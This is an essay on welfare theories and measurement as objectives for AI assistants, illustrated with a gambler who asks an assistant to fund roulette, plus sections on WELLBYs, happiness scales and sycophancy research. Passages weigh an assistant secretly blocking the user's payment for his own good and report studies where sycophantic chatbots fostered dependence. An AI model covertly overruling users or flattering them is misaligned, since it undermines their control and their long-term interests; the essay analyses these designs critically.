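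Kymlicka's main objection is that people make mistakes about what is good for them. In his example, someone prefers pizza for lunch without knowing that the pizza is poisoned, so ordering it would satisfy her preference but do her no good. He therefore treats wanting something as a prediction that it is worth having, and wanting it does not make the prediction true. Leon's belief that red is due is a mistake of this sort, because the chance of red on the next spin is still 18 in 37, or about 49%.

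### Adaptive preferences

People may also want less because they have learned to expect less. Jon Elster called these preferences adaptive in his essay "Sour grapes", which Sen and Williams included in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. Elster denies that the fox's opinion can justify keeping them from him, since he came to think them sour only because he could not have them.

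Suppose Leon once wanted to train as a chef. On a scale of his preferences, training scored 10 and an evening of roulette scored 4. After two colleges rejected him, training dropped to 2. When a place comes up at a third college, an assistant that uses his current preferences will not mention it. It would also record an improvement since the rejections, because Leon used to get his second choice and now gets his first.

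Amartya Sen worries that measuring welfare by people's desires distorts comparisons between rich and poor. In a passage Gabriel quotes, he writes that a person who has had "a life of misfortune" may be reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone raised in better circumstances. Sen and Williams add that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience needed to desire it. A system that allocated training places by how strongly people wanted them would give the fewest to people who had given up hope.

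Some changes of this kind are admirable, as when a violinist who loses a finger takes up composing and learns to value it. Elster distinguishes such deliberate planning of one's own character from adaptation that happens without the person's awareness, as when the fox disparages what he cannot have. This distinction can help an assistant that knows Leon's history, but his current choices might look the same in either case.

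### Informed preferences

The natural fix is to count only the preferences a person would have if they were thinking well. John Harsanyi, in another essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, defines a person's true preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. *Human Welfare*, a review of the volume in the London Review of Books, calls this "idealisation", following the editors.

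An assistant with this objective would tell Leon that earlier spins don't affect the next one and that playing costs him about £16 an hour. If he would stop when calm and well informed, the transfer is bad for him, however much he wants it tonight.

But he might keep playing, and say that £16 is a fair price for an hour's entertainment and that he would rather play than live somewhere with a decent kitchen. Gabriel, citing David Hume, points out that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any aim, including harming himself. Some philosophers say that it is also irrational to pursue worthless aims, such as spending your life counting blades of grass while your health and friendships suffer. Gabriel doubts that designers can rely on this view, because its supporters disagree about which aims are irrational.

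Information may not correct adaptive preferences either. Leon could know all about the third college and still not want to go. A defender of informed preferences can also require that the person would still hold the preference after learning where it came from. On this test, the assistant should discount Leon's dislike of cooking if it would fade once he understood that it began with two rejection letters, but otherwise the defender has to accept it.

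Relying on informed preferences also raises a technical difficulty. A fully informed Leon would not want a leaflet about the odds, because he would already know them, but the actual Leon needs one. The usual answer is to ask what the informed Leon would want for the actual Leon.

Kymlicka thinks the informed-preference account of welfare is right, but so vague that it is hard to apply. We cannot observe what people would want in conditions nobody has ever been in. He asks, for example, which religious beliefs a fully informed person would hold. A machine would have to answer many such questions, and its answers would depend on somebody's judgement about what counts as correct reasoning. He also notes that a person's preference can be satisfied without her knowing, even after her death, and it is unclear whether that makes her life go better.

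### Objective lists and capabilities

If some aims are bad for Leon even when he is well informed, something other than his preferences must make them bad. On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for a person whether or not he wants them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. Gabriel's list is closer to public policy and includes health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

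Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a related approach based on capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Sen's well-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. They may eat equally little, but the person who is fasting has food they could eat. An assessment of their capabilities would therefore distinguish between them, even if they ate the same amount.

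An assistant that promoted the goods on Gabriel's list would keep the £200 for the rent, since the list includes shelter but not roulette. An assistant that promoted capabilities would give more weight to which options Leon kept. It might protect his rent and his ability to stop gambling, and leave him free to spend the rest at the casino. Gabriel finds much to recommend in these views. He thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about what rationality requires, and he reports that capability measures have won some acceptance across cultures.

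The obvious objection is that a life could score well on the list without appealing to the person living it. Leon might end up healthy, housed, enrolled at a college and deeply bored. Parfit suggests that welfare may require a person both to have something worth having and to want or enjoy it.

Sen and Williams describe a version of this in which desire is an "admission condition". Something counts only if someone desires it, but the strength of the desire doesn't settle how much it counts. They also see a flaw, which is that a small change in desire can cause a large change in value. Suppose education is worth 100 points to anyone who wants it at all. If Leon's interest fades from slight to none, the value of education to him drops from 100 to 0. A designer could avoid the sudden drop by making the value grow gradually with the desire, but desire would then measure part of the value, and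 the person with faint hopes would again receive less.

### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel's list of things with which an AI might be aligned overlaps with these accounts of welfare.

| Target | What the assistant does | With Leon | Nearest account of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Sends the sum he typed, even if he typed £2,000 by mistake | None |
| Expressed intentions | What he intends it to do | Notices the slip and sends £200 | None |
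| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Keeps the casino account topped up | Satisfied preferences |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Depends on whether he would still play once he knew the odds | Informed preferences |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Keeps the rent money safe | Objective lists and capabilities |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | May also consider his landlord and sister | None |

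Pleasure and valued experiences have no row of their own. Gabriel mentions them only as theories of well-being that some philosophers hold, then turns to accounts with several components. Kymlicka has no counterpart to instructions and intentions because they concern whether the assistant has understood Leon. Values go beyond welfare, since they can include justice or the worth of the natural environment.

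Kymlicka is also asking what makes a life go well, while Gabriel is asking what an AI should follow. Someone could agree with Kymlicka that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences and still want their AI assistant to follow their stated intentions, because they don't trust its guesses about what they would want if they knew more.

The lists are most alike on revealed preferences. Gabriel says it is unclear why these should have any authority over what a machine does. They may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. But, citing the second edition of Kymlicka's book, he says people choose badly for many reasons, so what is good for them can differ systematically from the preferences they reveal. If people's errors were random, a large enough dataset would average them out. Gamblers' errors mostly run in one direction, so more data would only make a machine more confident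 of the wrong answer.

Kymlicka objects that what a person prefers may not be good for her. Revealed preferences raise a further problem, because what she does may not reflect what she prefers. Ng and Russell, who devised inverse reinforcement learning, recognised that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

A model that AI researchers often use shows how bad this can be. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, it assumes that the probability of a choice c is proportional to

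exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the expected utility of the choice, here a number for the person's preferences, and β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. With only two options, playing and stopping, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × [U(play) − U(stop)]). If Leon plays on nine nights out of ten, the ratio is 9, so β times the difference in utility is about 2.2. With β set at 1, playing is worth 2.2 more to him than stopping. But β = −1 fits the data equally well, and then he prefers stopping by 2.2 and usually does the opposite of what he wants. Researchers normally assume that β is positive. That is reasonable for a woman making coffee, and much less so for an addict. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a preference for simpler models does not remove the problem.

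Gabriel adds that choices give little information about rare situations, such as emergencies. He also repeats the objections about self-harm and adaptation, and notes that people have preferences about how others should live, which raise questions of equality.

He ends with values because he thinks interests are not enough. A society might avoid violence by scapegoating an innocent person, and this would be wrong even if it served the collective interest. The example counts against maximising total welfare, but a welfarist need not change her theory of welfare in response, since the example leaves open what is good for each person.

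### The values behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to taking preferences as the starting point. They call a set of assumptions in AI research "preferentist", including that a utility function can represent human preferences and that preferences adequately represent human values. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to choose.

Leon's request for £200 reflects several considerations. He values excitement, he wants his sister to be able to rely on him, and he thinks some ways of losing money are reckless and others merely unlucky. Philosophers call "reckless" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates an act. An assistant that learned only how Leon ranks playing and stopping would miss these considerations, and would have little information to guide it when he inherited some money or became a father. Sen and Williams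 had criticised utilitarians for a similar "reduction", treating interests, ideals, aspirations and desires all as preferences on the same level.

Preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Philosophers often argue for this by considering a small improvement to one option. Suppose Leon is choosing between a warehouse job near his sister and a job as a cook on a ferry, and he prefers neither. If he found them equally good, an extra £50 a year on the ferry should make him prefer that job, but it doesn't. No utility function can represent this, because if the two jobs had the same utility and the £50 added any, the improved ferry job would have the higher utility.

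Leon may lack a complete ranking of the jobs only because he lacks information, and sometimes that must be the explanation. But it is hard to see what he could learn that would settle exactly how much time with his sister is worth in terms of a life at sea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some values have no common measure.

They suggest representing such preferences with several numbers or with a range. The warehouse might be worth between 50 and 60 and the ferry between 40 and 70, so neither is better. This is more accurate, but the ranges add up when the machine sums across people. If each of 1,000 people has a range 20 points wide, the total has a range 20,000 points wide, and the machine may be unable to rank two policies whose midpoints are 5,000 points apart. It could still reject an option that was clearly worse than another, but it would have no single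 total to maximise when choosing among the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use learned reward functions only for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They think a general assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant might remind Leon of what he said on Sunday before doing anything with his money. A welfarist could accept those standards as a practical guide, and would then want to know whether people's lives go better when assistants follow them.

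### Paternalism and Positive Alignment

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for their own good. An assistant that maximises welfare has little reason to be paternalistic if welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, but it will sometimes have a reason to overrule a person if welfare can differ from what they want.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, try to keep the concern for welfare without overruling people. They come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which studied mental illness much more than what makes a life good. They argue that a system trained mainly to avoid harm ends up in a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". Such an assistant might send Leon's £200 and include a helpline number. They want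 AI that actively supports flourishing, which in the research they cite includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships.

They also want people to choose their own aims. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. One user may want a system that simply follows instructions, and another may pick one that holds her to her long-term plans.

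This fits Leon's case well if he gave the authority on Sunday. He could have told the assistant to block payments to casinos for six months, whatever he said later. Gamblers in Britain can already make a similar commitment through GAMSTOP, which bars them from licensed gambling websites for a period they choose and doesn't let them cancel early. But Leon withdraws his consent on Tuesday night. Both choices are his, so the rule that he should choose his own aims doesn't determine which one the assistant should obey. Parfit's appeal to global preferences supports Sunday's choice, although people sometimes have good reasons for changing their minds, even late at night.

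Whether the condition is compatible with maximising welfare depends on how choice relates to welfare. Suppose Leon has authorised nothing, and his welfare will be 50 if the assistant sends the money and 60 if it secretly blocks the site. An assistant that maximises welfare will block the site. A defender of choice might reply that directing one's own life is part of welfare, so overruling Leon lowers his welfare by 15. Blocking then yields 45, and the assistant sends the money. But if he is about to lose his home, and blocking would otherwise bring him to 80, it yields 65 even after the deduction, and the assistant overrules him. Counting autonomy as part of welfare gives it some weight, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it.

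One could instead define welfare as success in the aims a person has chosen for himself. Thwarting Leon's considered aims would then no longer count as improving his life. But as Zinke's distinction implies, the assistant could still steer him towards aims that are easy to achieve. To prevent this, a designer would have to restrict how the assistant may influence him, even when a little manipulation would make him more successful.

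The remaining option is to treat consent as a limit, so the assistant does the best it can for Leon within what he has authorised. Laukkonen and colleagues seem closest to this, since they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. An assistant designed this way would knowingly accept 50 when it could have achieved 60. Its designer can still be a welfarist about which outcome is better, but she has given up consequentialism about what the assistant should do. Sen and Williams also connect utilitarianism's neglect of autonomy with its consequentialist structure.

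A utilitarian can defend the same limit indirectly, because assistants make mistakes about what is good for people. If Leon gains 10 points when the assistant is right to overrule him and loses 20 when it is wrong, it should overrule him only if it is right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right less often than that, a firm rule against overruling people would do more good than case-by-case judgement. This argument for the rule would weaken as the assistant got better at predicting how Leon's life would go.

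## Measuring welfare and comparing it between people

A rule about when an assistant may overrule Leon depends on how often the assistant is right about what is good for him. Working that out requires checking how his life goes afterwards, but nobody can observe his welfare directly, whichever account of welfare is correct. Economists, psychologists and software companies so rely on proxies, such as what he would pay for something, how he rates his life, how he feels at a given moment, or whether he keeps using a product. A designer who wants to add up the welfare of many people also needs a rating of 8 from Leon to represent the same level of welfare as an 8 from his sister.

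### Willingness to pay

A person's willingness to pay for something is the largest sum she would give up to have it. Economists estimate it by asking people or by looking at what they buy, including how much more they pay for houses on quiet streets. In cost-benefit analysis, they add up these sums for everyone who gains from a policy, subtract what it would take to compensate the losers, and favour the policy if the result is positive. The method suits the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, and it measures benefits as different as cleaner air and a shorter commute in the same unit.

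But richer people can offer more money. Suppose a city can build a footbridge near Farah, who earns £20,000 a year, or near George, who earns £200,000. Either bridge would save its user twenty minutes a day. Farah would pay £100 for hers and George £600 for his, so George's bridge ranks higher in the analysis. Economists often assume that utility (here, welfare) rises with the logarithm of income, so that the benefit of an extra pound is inversely proportional to a person's income. On that assumption, £100 matters as much to Farah as £1,000 does to George, so her bridge does more good.

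An analyst can correct for this by multiplying Farah's £100 by ten, but that relies on an assumption about how much money matters to different people, which is itself a comparison of their welfare. Willingness to pay also reflects people's mistakes. For example, Leon would pay £200 tonight to keep playing roulette.

### Asking people about their lives

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people four questions about their well-being, which HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reproduces. One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others are about how worthwhile people find what they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt. People answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Another common question, which *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) quotes, describes a ladder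 with the best possible life "for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom.

A question about life satisfaction lets each respondent decide how much her health matters compared with her job or her friends, so researchers don't have to. But she can only judge the life she thinks she has, so Leon might answer 8 if he believed a forged bank statement. The words "for you" also allow expectations to affect the answer. Someone who has stopped hoping for a decent flat may place himself high on the ladder, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again.

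A hedonist would rather know how people feel from moment to moment. Researchers can prompt people on their phones at random times and ask how they feel, or ask about the previous day, as the British survey does. People then have less to remember and summarise. A single bad day can give a misleading picture of one person, but good and bad days should roughly balance in a survey of thousands. The larger problem is that feelings may be a poor guide to what an experience is worth. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the designers of Jeremy) argues for AI that serves long-term well-being and gives the example of a woman in labour who is in great pain and also extremely happy. A survey that measured only her pain would rate the experience as very bad.

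Other researchers ask about several parts of life separately. The best-known scale comes from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) explains how he chose its domains. Each had to be something that nearly everyone wants and that people want for its own sake. Five qualified: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. A longer version adds financial stability, which VanderWeele treats as a means of keeping the other five.

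A scale of this kind can reveal that a cheerful person is ill or lonely. It also requires researchers to decide how much weight to give each domain, whereas the single question left that to the respondent. If one person scores 8 in all six domains, and another scores 9 in five of them and 3 for relationships, both average 8. Whether they are equally well off depends on whether a good job can make up for poor relationships, which researchers can't tell from the survey data.

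### The WELLBY

A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Raising someone from 6 to 7 for two years produces two WELLBYs, and so does raising four people by half a point for one year.

The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) presents this kind of adding up as the classical utilitarian approach. Every person and every point counts equally, so moving one person from 2 to 3 is worth the same as moving another from 8 to 9, which a prioritarian would deny. The paper also describes adding up a person's points over a lifetime, with a discount for future years that a strict utilitarian would reject.

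The British government uses the WELLBY in deciding how to spend public money. The Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being supplements the Green Book, its handbook for these decisions. Officials can use evidence about well-being to choose objectives, narrow down a list of options, compare those that remain and evaluate a policy afterwards. In a cost-benefit analysis they can also convert WELLBYs into money. As the OECD explains in *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, analysts first estimate the change in life satisfaction and then multiply it by the value of a WELLBY. The background paper to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* gives a central value of £13,000, and HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives a range of £10,000 to £16,000 around it. The low figure comes from the value that the Green Book already placed on a year of life in full health, and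 the high one from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

Suppose a befriending scheme would raise the life satisfaction of 2,000 lonely people by 0.3 points for 18 months. That makes 2,000 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 900 WELLBYs, worth £11.7 million at the central value and between £9 million and £14.4 million across the range. If the scheme costs £8 million, its benefits exceed its cost at any value in the range, but if it costs £10 million, the result depends on which value the analyst picks.

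Unlike willingness to pay, this method values a point equally whether Farah or George receives it. But the costs are still in pounds, and a pound of tax probably reduces Farah's life satisfaction more than George's. The Treasury says that income becomes less important for well-being as it increases. So a single exchange rate between pounds and points can be right only on average.

The government doesn't simply maximise WELLBYs either. The current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) dates from February 2026. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says that value for money is now a balanced judgement that no single headline figure decides, and that officials should also consider risk, effects they cannot value in money, and who gains or loses. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves,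 told Parliament in June that the new edition reaffirms the importance of considering well-being.

### Whether the answers do more than rank

Counting WELLBYs makes sense only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of welfare. Economists write a person's answer as

R = r(H)

where H is how happy she really is, R is the number she gives, and r is her reporting function. All we can safely assume about r is that it is increasing, so that a happier person gives an answer at least as high. The step from 7 to 8 might represent a much larger gain in happiness than the step from 2 to 3.

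The way answers translate into true welfare can change which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose both members of group P answer 5, while the members of group Q answer 1 and 8. Group P has the higher average answer, at 5 compared with 4.5. But if true welfare is the square of the answer, group Q has the higher average welfare, at 32.5 compared with 25.

| Group | Answers | Mean answer | True welfare | Mean true welfare |
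|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 and 5 | 5 | 25 and 25 | 25 |
| Q | 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 1 and 64 | 32.5 |

P has the higher mean answer, but Q has the higher mean welfare. Squaring the answers doesn't change the order of the four individuals, so a survey that only ranks people is equally consistent with both columns. Raising the answers to any power above about 1.35 would also give Q the higher mean.

Some comparisons come out the same whichever increasing function is used. If P's answers were 5 and 8 and Q's were 4 and 7, P would always rank ahead, because its worse-off member scores higher than Q's worse-off member and its better-off member scores higher than Q's better-off member.

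Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that safe cases of this kind hardly ever occur in real data. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who choose the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But a bell curve fitted to ranked answers has no natural scale, so we could equally take true happiness to be the exponential of whatever the curve describes. If a group's curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average happiness then becomes

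exp(μ + σ²/2)

and a group with a lower μ can overtake if its members differ more from one another. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average is about 2.7. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 1.5, it is about 4.2. Whenever the two groups' spreads differ at all, some stretching of this kind will reverse their order. Bond and Lang applied such transformations to nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all nine, using transformations they considered plausible.

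One reply is to stop using averages. If we rank a group's members from least to most happy, stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) therefore proposes treating the published estimates as estimates of the median. This makes many claims about the typical person defensible, but it is little use to a utilitarian, who needs the total. A group scoring 0, 6 and 6 has a higher median than a group scoring 5, 5 and 5, but a lower total (12 rather than 15).

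A second reply is that reversals are possible but unlikely. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that people use it roughly linearly. In German data, they found reversals to be impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

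### Evidence from what people do next

Researchers can test whether people's reported feelings predict their behaviour, even though they cannot check the feelings directly. Kaiser and Oswald did this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), using surveys that followed the same people for years in Germany (1984 to 2018), the United Kingdom (1996 to 2020) and Australia (2001 to 2020), with roughly 700,000 observations in all. People rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia, and from 1 to 7 in the United Kingdom. Kaiser and Oswald then compared these ratings with whether people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

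They then compared how well two models predicted these events. One used only the satisfaction score, and the other used facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table gives the share of the variation each model explained (the adjusted R-squared), with the satisfaction score first.

| Event | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
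| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing job | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Hospital stay | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

In nine of the twelve cases, the single number did better than a long list of facts about people's circumstances. Most of the margins are small, and both models also adjust for age, year and each person's own average, so the gap between the models matters more than how well either does alone. Even so, people make up the number in a few seconds, and it clearly isn't random if it does this well.

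Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. The relationship curves slightly, most visibly for separations in Britain, and is closest to a straight line in the part of the scale where most answers fall (7 to 10 in Germany and Australia).

This is weaker evidence for equal steps than it appears, because the shape of the graph also depends on how behaviour responds to satisfaction. Suppose true satisfaction is the square of the answer, and the chance of leaving falls in proportion to the square root of true satisfaction. The two curves then cancel out, and the graph shows a straight line. It would be odd for them to cancel in four areas of life and three countries, but it could happen if people respond to dissatisfaction in the same curved way everywhere. The study also compares each person only with herself in other years, so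 it can't show that Leon's 8 represents the same satisfaction as his sister's 8.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how unequal the steps between people's answers on a scale would have to be to overturn published results. Their measure, C, is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest value it could take. C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. For example, squaring the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 gives ten steps in the proportions 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, so C is about 0.19. In experiments, they found that many people use these scales linearly or nearly so, and that extreme departures are rare.

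They then reproduced 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the results can change sign if any increasing transformation is allowed, compared with about 25% under transformations that their experiments make plausible. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. Bond and Lang are therefore right that such reversals are logically possible, but the practical risk is much smaller than they suggest, although 25% is still a lot.

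A machine that maximises welfare needs estimates of how large one benefit is compared with another. Kaiser and Lepinteur found the data much less reliable for this than for the sign of an effect. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment varied substantially under plausible transformations of the scale. Suppose a budget can pay for job placements that move 100 people from 3 to 5, or for grants that move 250 people from 7 to 8. Taken at face value, the grants add 250 points and the placements 200. If true welfare is the square root of the reported score, the placements add about 50 and the grants about 46. Both programmes help people under any increasing transformation, but which one helps more depends on the shape of the scale.

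### Comparing one person with another

Even if each person's own steps were all equal, comparing people would still be a problem, because Leon's steps might be twice the size of his sister's. Harriet's choices about the temperature raised the same difficulty, since multiplying all her utilities by ten would not change what she chose.

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could scientifically compare welfare between people. He argued that we can observe what two people choose, but no observation shows that one of them gets more satisfaction from it. He later retold a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but could see no experiment that would prove the Brahmin wrong. He accepted that governments could treat people as equally capable of happiness, provided that economists admitted this was a moral assumption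 and not a finding. According to Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists then came to associate utility with preferences and largely gave up measuring feelings until the 1970s.

Robbins's standard is hard to meet. By the same reasoning, we can't observe that other people feel anything, yet we are confident that a man with a broken leg is in more pain than a man with a paper cut. We infer this from their behaviour and the similarity of their bodies. The Brahmin's claim fits badly with what we know about human nervous systems. Such inferences support rough comparisons, but they don't tell us whether Leon gets 10% more out of an evening with friends than his sister does. Brain scans may not help much either because, as Kaiser and Oswald point out, a researcher who looks for happiness in the brain must first trust what people report about it.

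John Harsanyi proposed comparing people's welfare by imagining being each of them. To compare Ana with Ben, I imagine living in Ana's circumstances with her tastes, upbringing and character, then do the same for Ben, and ask which I would prefer. If I dislike opera and keep my own tastes when I imagine myself in Ben's seat, I can't learn what the evening is worth to him. Harsanyi assumed that once we allow for such differences, the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so a single function could in principle give anyone's welfare from their situation and characteristics. Comparisons between people would then be factual claims, however uncertain.

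That assumption is plausible for pain and hunger, but less so where people disagree about what makes life worth living. If I would rather be a contented poet than a contented banker, I may only be expressing my admiration for poets. A banker might choose the other way, and neither preference would show who is better off.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow started from the position that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. In the second edition of his book, in 1963, he discussed judgements of what he called "extended sympathy", in which state x is better for person A than state y is for person B. For example, it is better to be Ana with flu in a warm flat than Ben with flu in a doorway. The comparison includes Ana's and Ben's personal characteristics, much as it includes their wealth. This is easier for the judge than Harsanyi's exercise, since she only has to rank the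 two positions. But a utilitarian cannot tell from the ranking alone whether giving Ben a blanket would help him more than taking it from Ana would hurt her.

Another approach avoids judging people's feelings by giving everyone the same range. For each person, the designer sets the worst available option at 0 and the best at 1, and places the others in between:

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

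Here u is a number representing the person's preferences. Multiplying all of Harriet's utilities by ten no longer makes any difference, because the ten cancels out.

Suppose a clinic has one appointment left. Dora has a severe migraine, Evan has a mild rash, and both want it. Each scores 1 for getting the appointment and 0 for missing it, so the two choices tie under this method. Now suppose the clinic could also send both of them home and charge Evan £500. He thinks this is ten times as bad as just missing the appointment, so missing it rises to 0.9 on his scale. Giving Dora the appointment now scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and giving it to Evan scores 1, so adding an option that nobody would choose has broken the tie in Dora's favour.

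Normalising is easier to defend as a way of giving everyone an equal say, as in a vote, than as a measurement of welfare. The ladder question does something similar by setting each person's worst possible life at 0 and their best at 10. Adding up the answers then assumes that the distance between the two is the same for everyone, including someone whose illness rules out most of what other people hope for.

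How much this matters depends on how many people a system compares. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how individuals use the scale are largely unrelated to their observable characteristics. If so, a government comparing 10,000 renters with 10,000 homeowners can expect the differences to average out. But Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the idea that everyone shares one reporting function. Kaiser and Lepinteur have the more direct evidence, since they asked people how they use the scale instead of inferring it from patterns in the answers. Still, averaging doesn't help an assistant that has to choose between Harriet and Ivan. People also gave these answers when nothing depended on them. If the clinic gave appointments to whoever reported the lowest satisfaction, Evan might understate his and report a 1.

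### Approval now and well-being later

Companies that run AI systems can measure their users' reactions much more cheaply. They can track what users think of a reply at the time (approval), through a thumbs-up button or a choice between two replies, and what users do (engagement), such as staying for another twenty minutes or coming back the next day. Leon would approve of an assistant that sent his £200 to the casino, and he would probably use it again within the hour.

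Anderson and Kumar's group argue that training on immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up, favours agreement and reassurance over advice that helps people later. They describe the difficulty of training on later benefits as a problem of assigning credit. If Leon exchanges 400 messages with an assistant and is happier six months later, it is hard to say which replies helped, or whether any did. A thumbs-up, by contrast, comes straight after a single reply and is very easy to collect.

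The strongest evidence they cite comes from other people's studies. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people readily took personal advice from AI systems, but their well-being did not improve as a result. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic models, which agree with users without good reason, made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to help others.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots reported less satisfaction with their face-to-face social lives and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that judged the two versions by return visits would have chosen the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives. The trial measured only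 one part of well-being for a short time, so it doesn't show which version was worse for people overall.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly by Google researchers, collects evidence of this kind from existing studies of thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. One year-long study of cancer specialists found early gains in productivity along with a gradual loss of expertise. However, other results show that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some friends, and that well-designed tutoring systems can improve learning. The evidence therefore supports the claim that immediate approval does not show whether an AI tutor is teaching a student or doing her homework for her, but not the broader claim that pleasing people harms them.

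The remedies are still proposals. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being and takes account of later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards their goals. Users could ask for a "concierge" that does what they say, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them, and could always overrule the AI. Ruan and colleagues propose a "return on flourishing", which would compare how much an AI system improves people's lives with the system's costs and risks. Large gains in one part of life could not make up for unacceptable losses in another. They have not yet tested it in a field trial, and they warn against using it as a ready-made reward.

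### A benchmark for flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues measured the quality of AI systems' answers. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other religious organisations, directed the research. The team put 1,229 questions to 28 leading language models of the time. Some questions had a correct answer, as in a professional licensing exam, and others described a realistic situation and asked for advice. The team told other language models to act as experts in different fields and judge the advice. The best models scored 72 out of 100, and the weakest areas were faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose.

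Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions are VanderWeele's. The team added the seventh, faith and spirituality, on the basis of research by the Barna Group, an organisation that studies faith and culture. VanderWeele regarded a religious community as one route to flourishing, alongside family, work and education, rather than as a separate part of it.

The addition affects the results because the team combines the scores using a geometric mean, which for seven scores is the seventh root of their product, so that a model can't make up for one very poor score with several good ones. A model that scores 80 in six dimensions and 20 in faith has an ordinary average of about 71 and a geometric mean of about 66. Without the faith dimension, it would score 80. A designer who doubts that faith belongs on the list could reasonably rank the models differently.

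The team did not follow any users, so the scores don't measure whether people who take a model's advice end up healthier or less lonely. Hilliard and colleagues support using models as judges by citing research in which a model agreed with human judgements more often than humans agreed with each other. That is evidence that such a judge can predict which replies people will prefer, but the studies of sycophancy give a reason not to treat those preferences as a measure of welfare. Such a benchmark may still help catch bad advice before anyone receives it.

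### Subsidies in return for happiness

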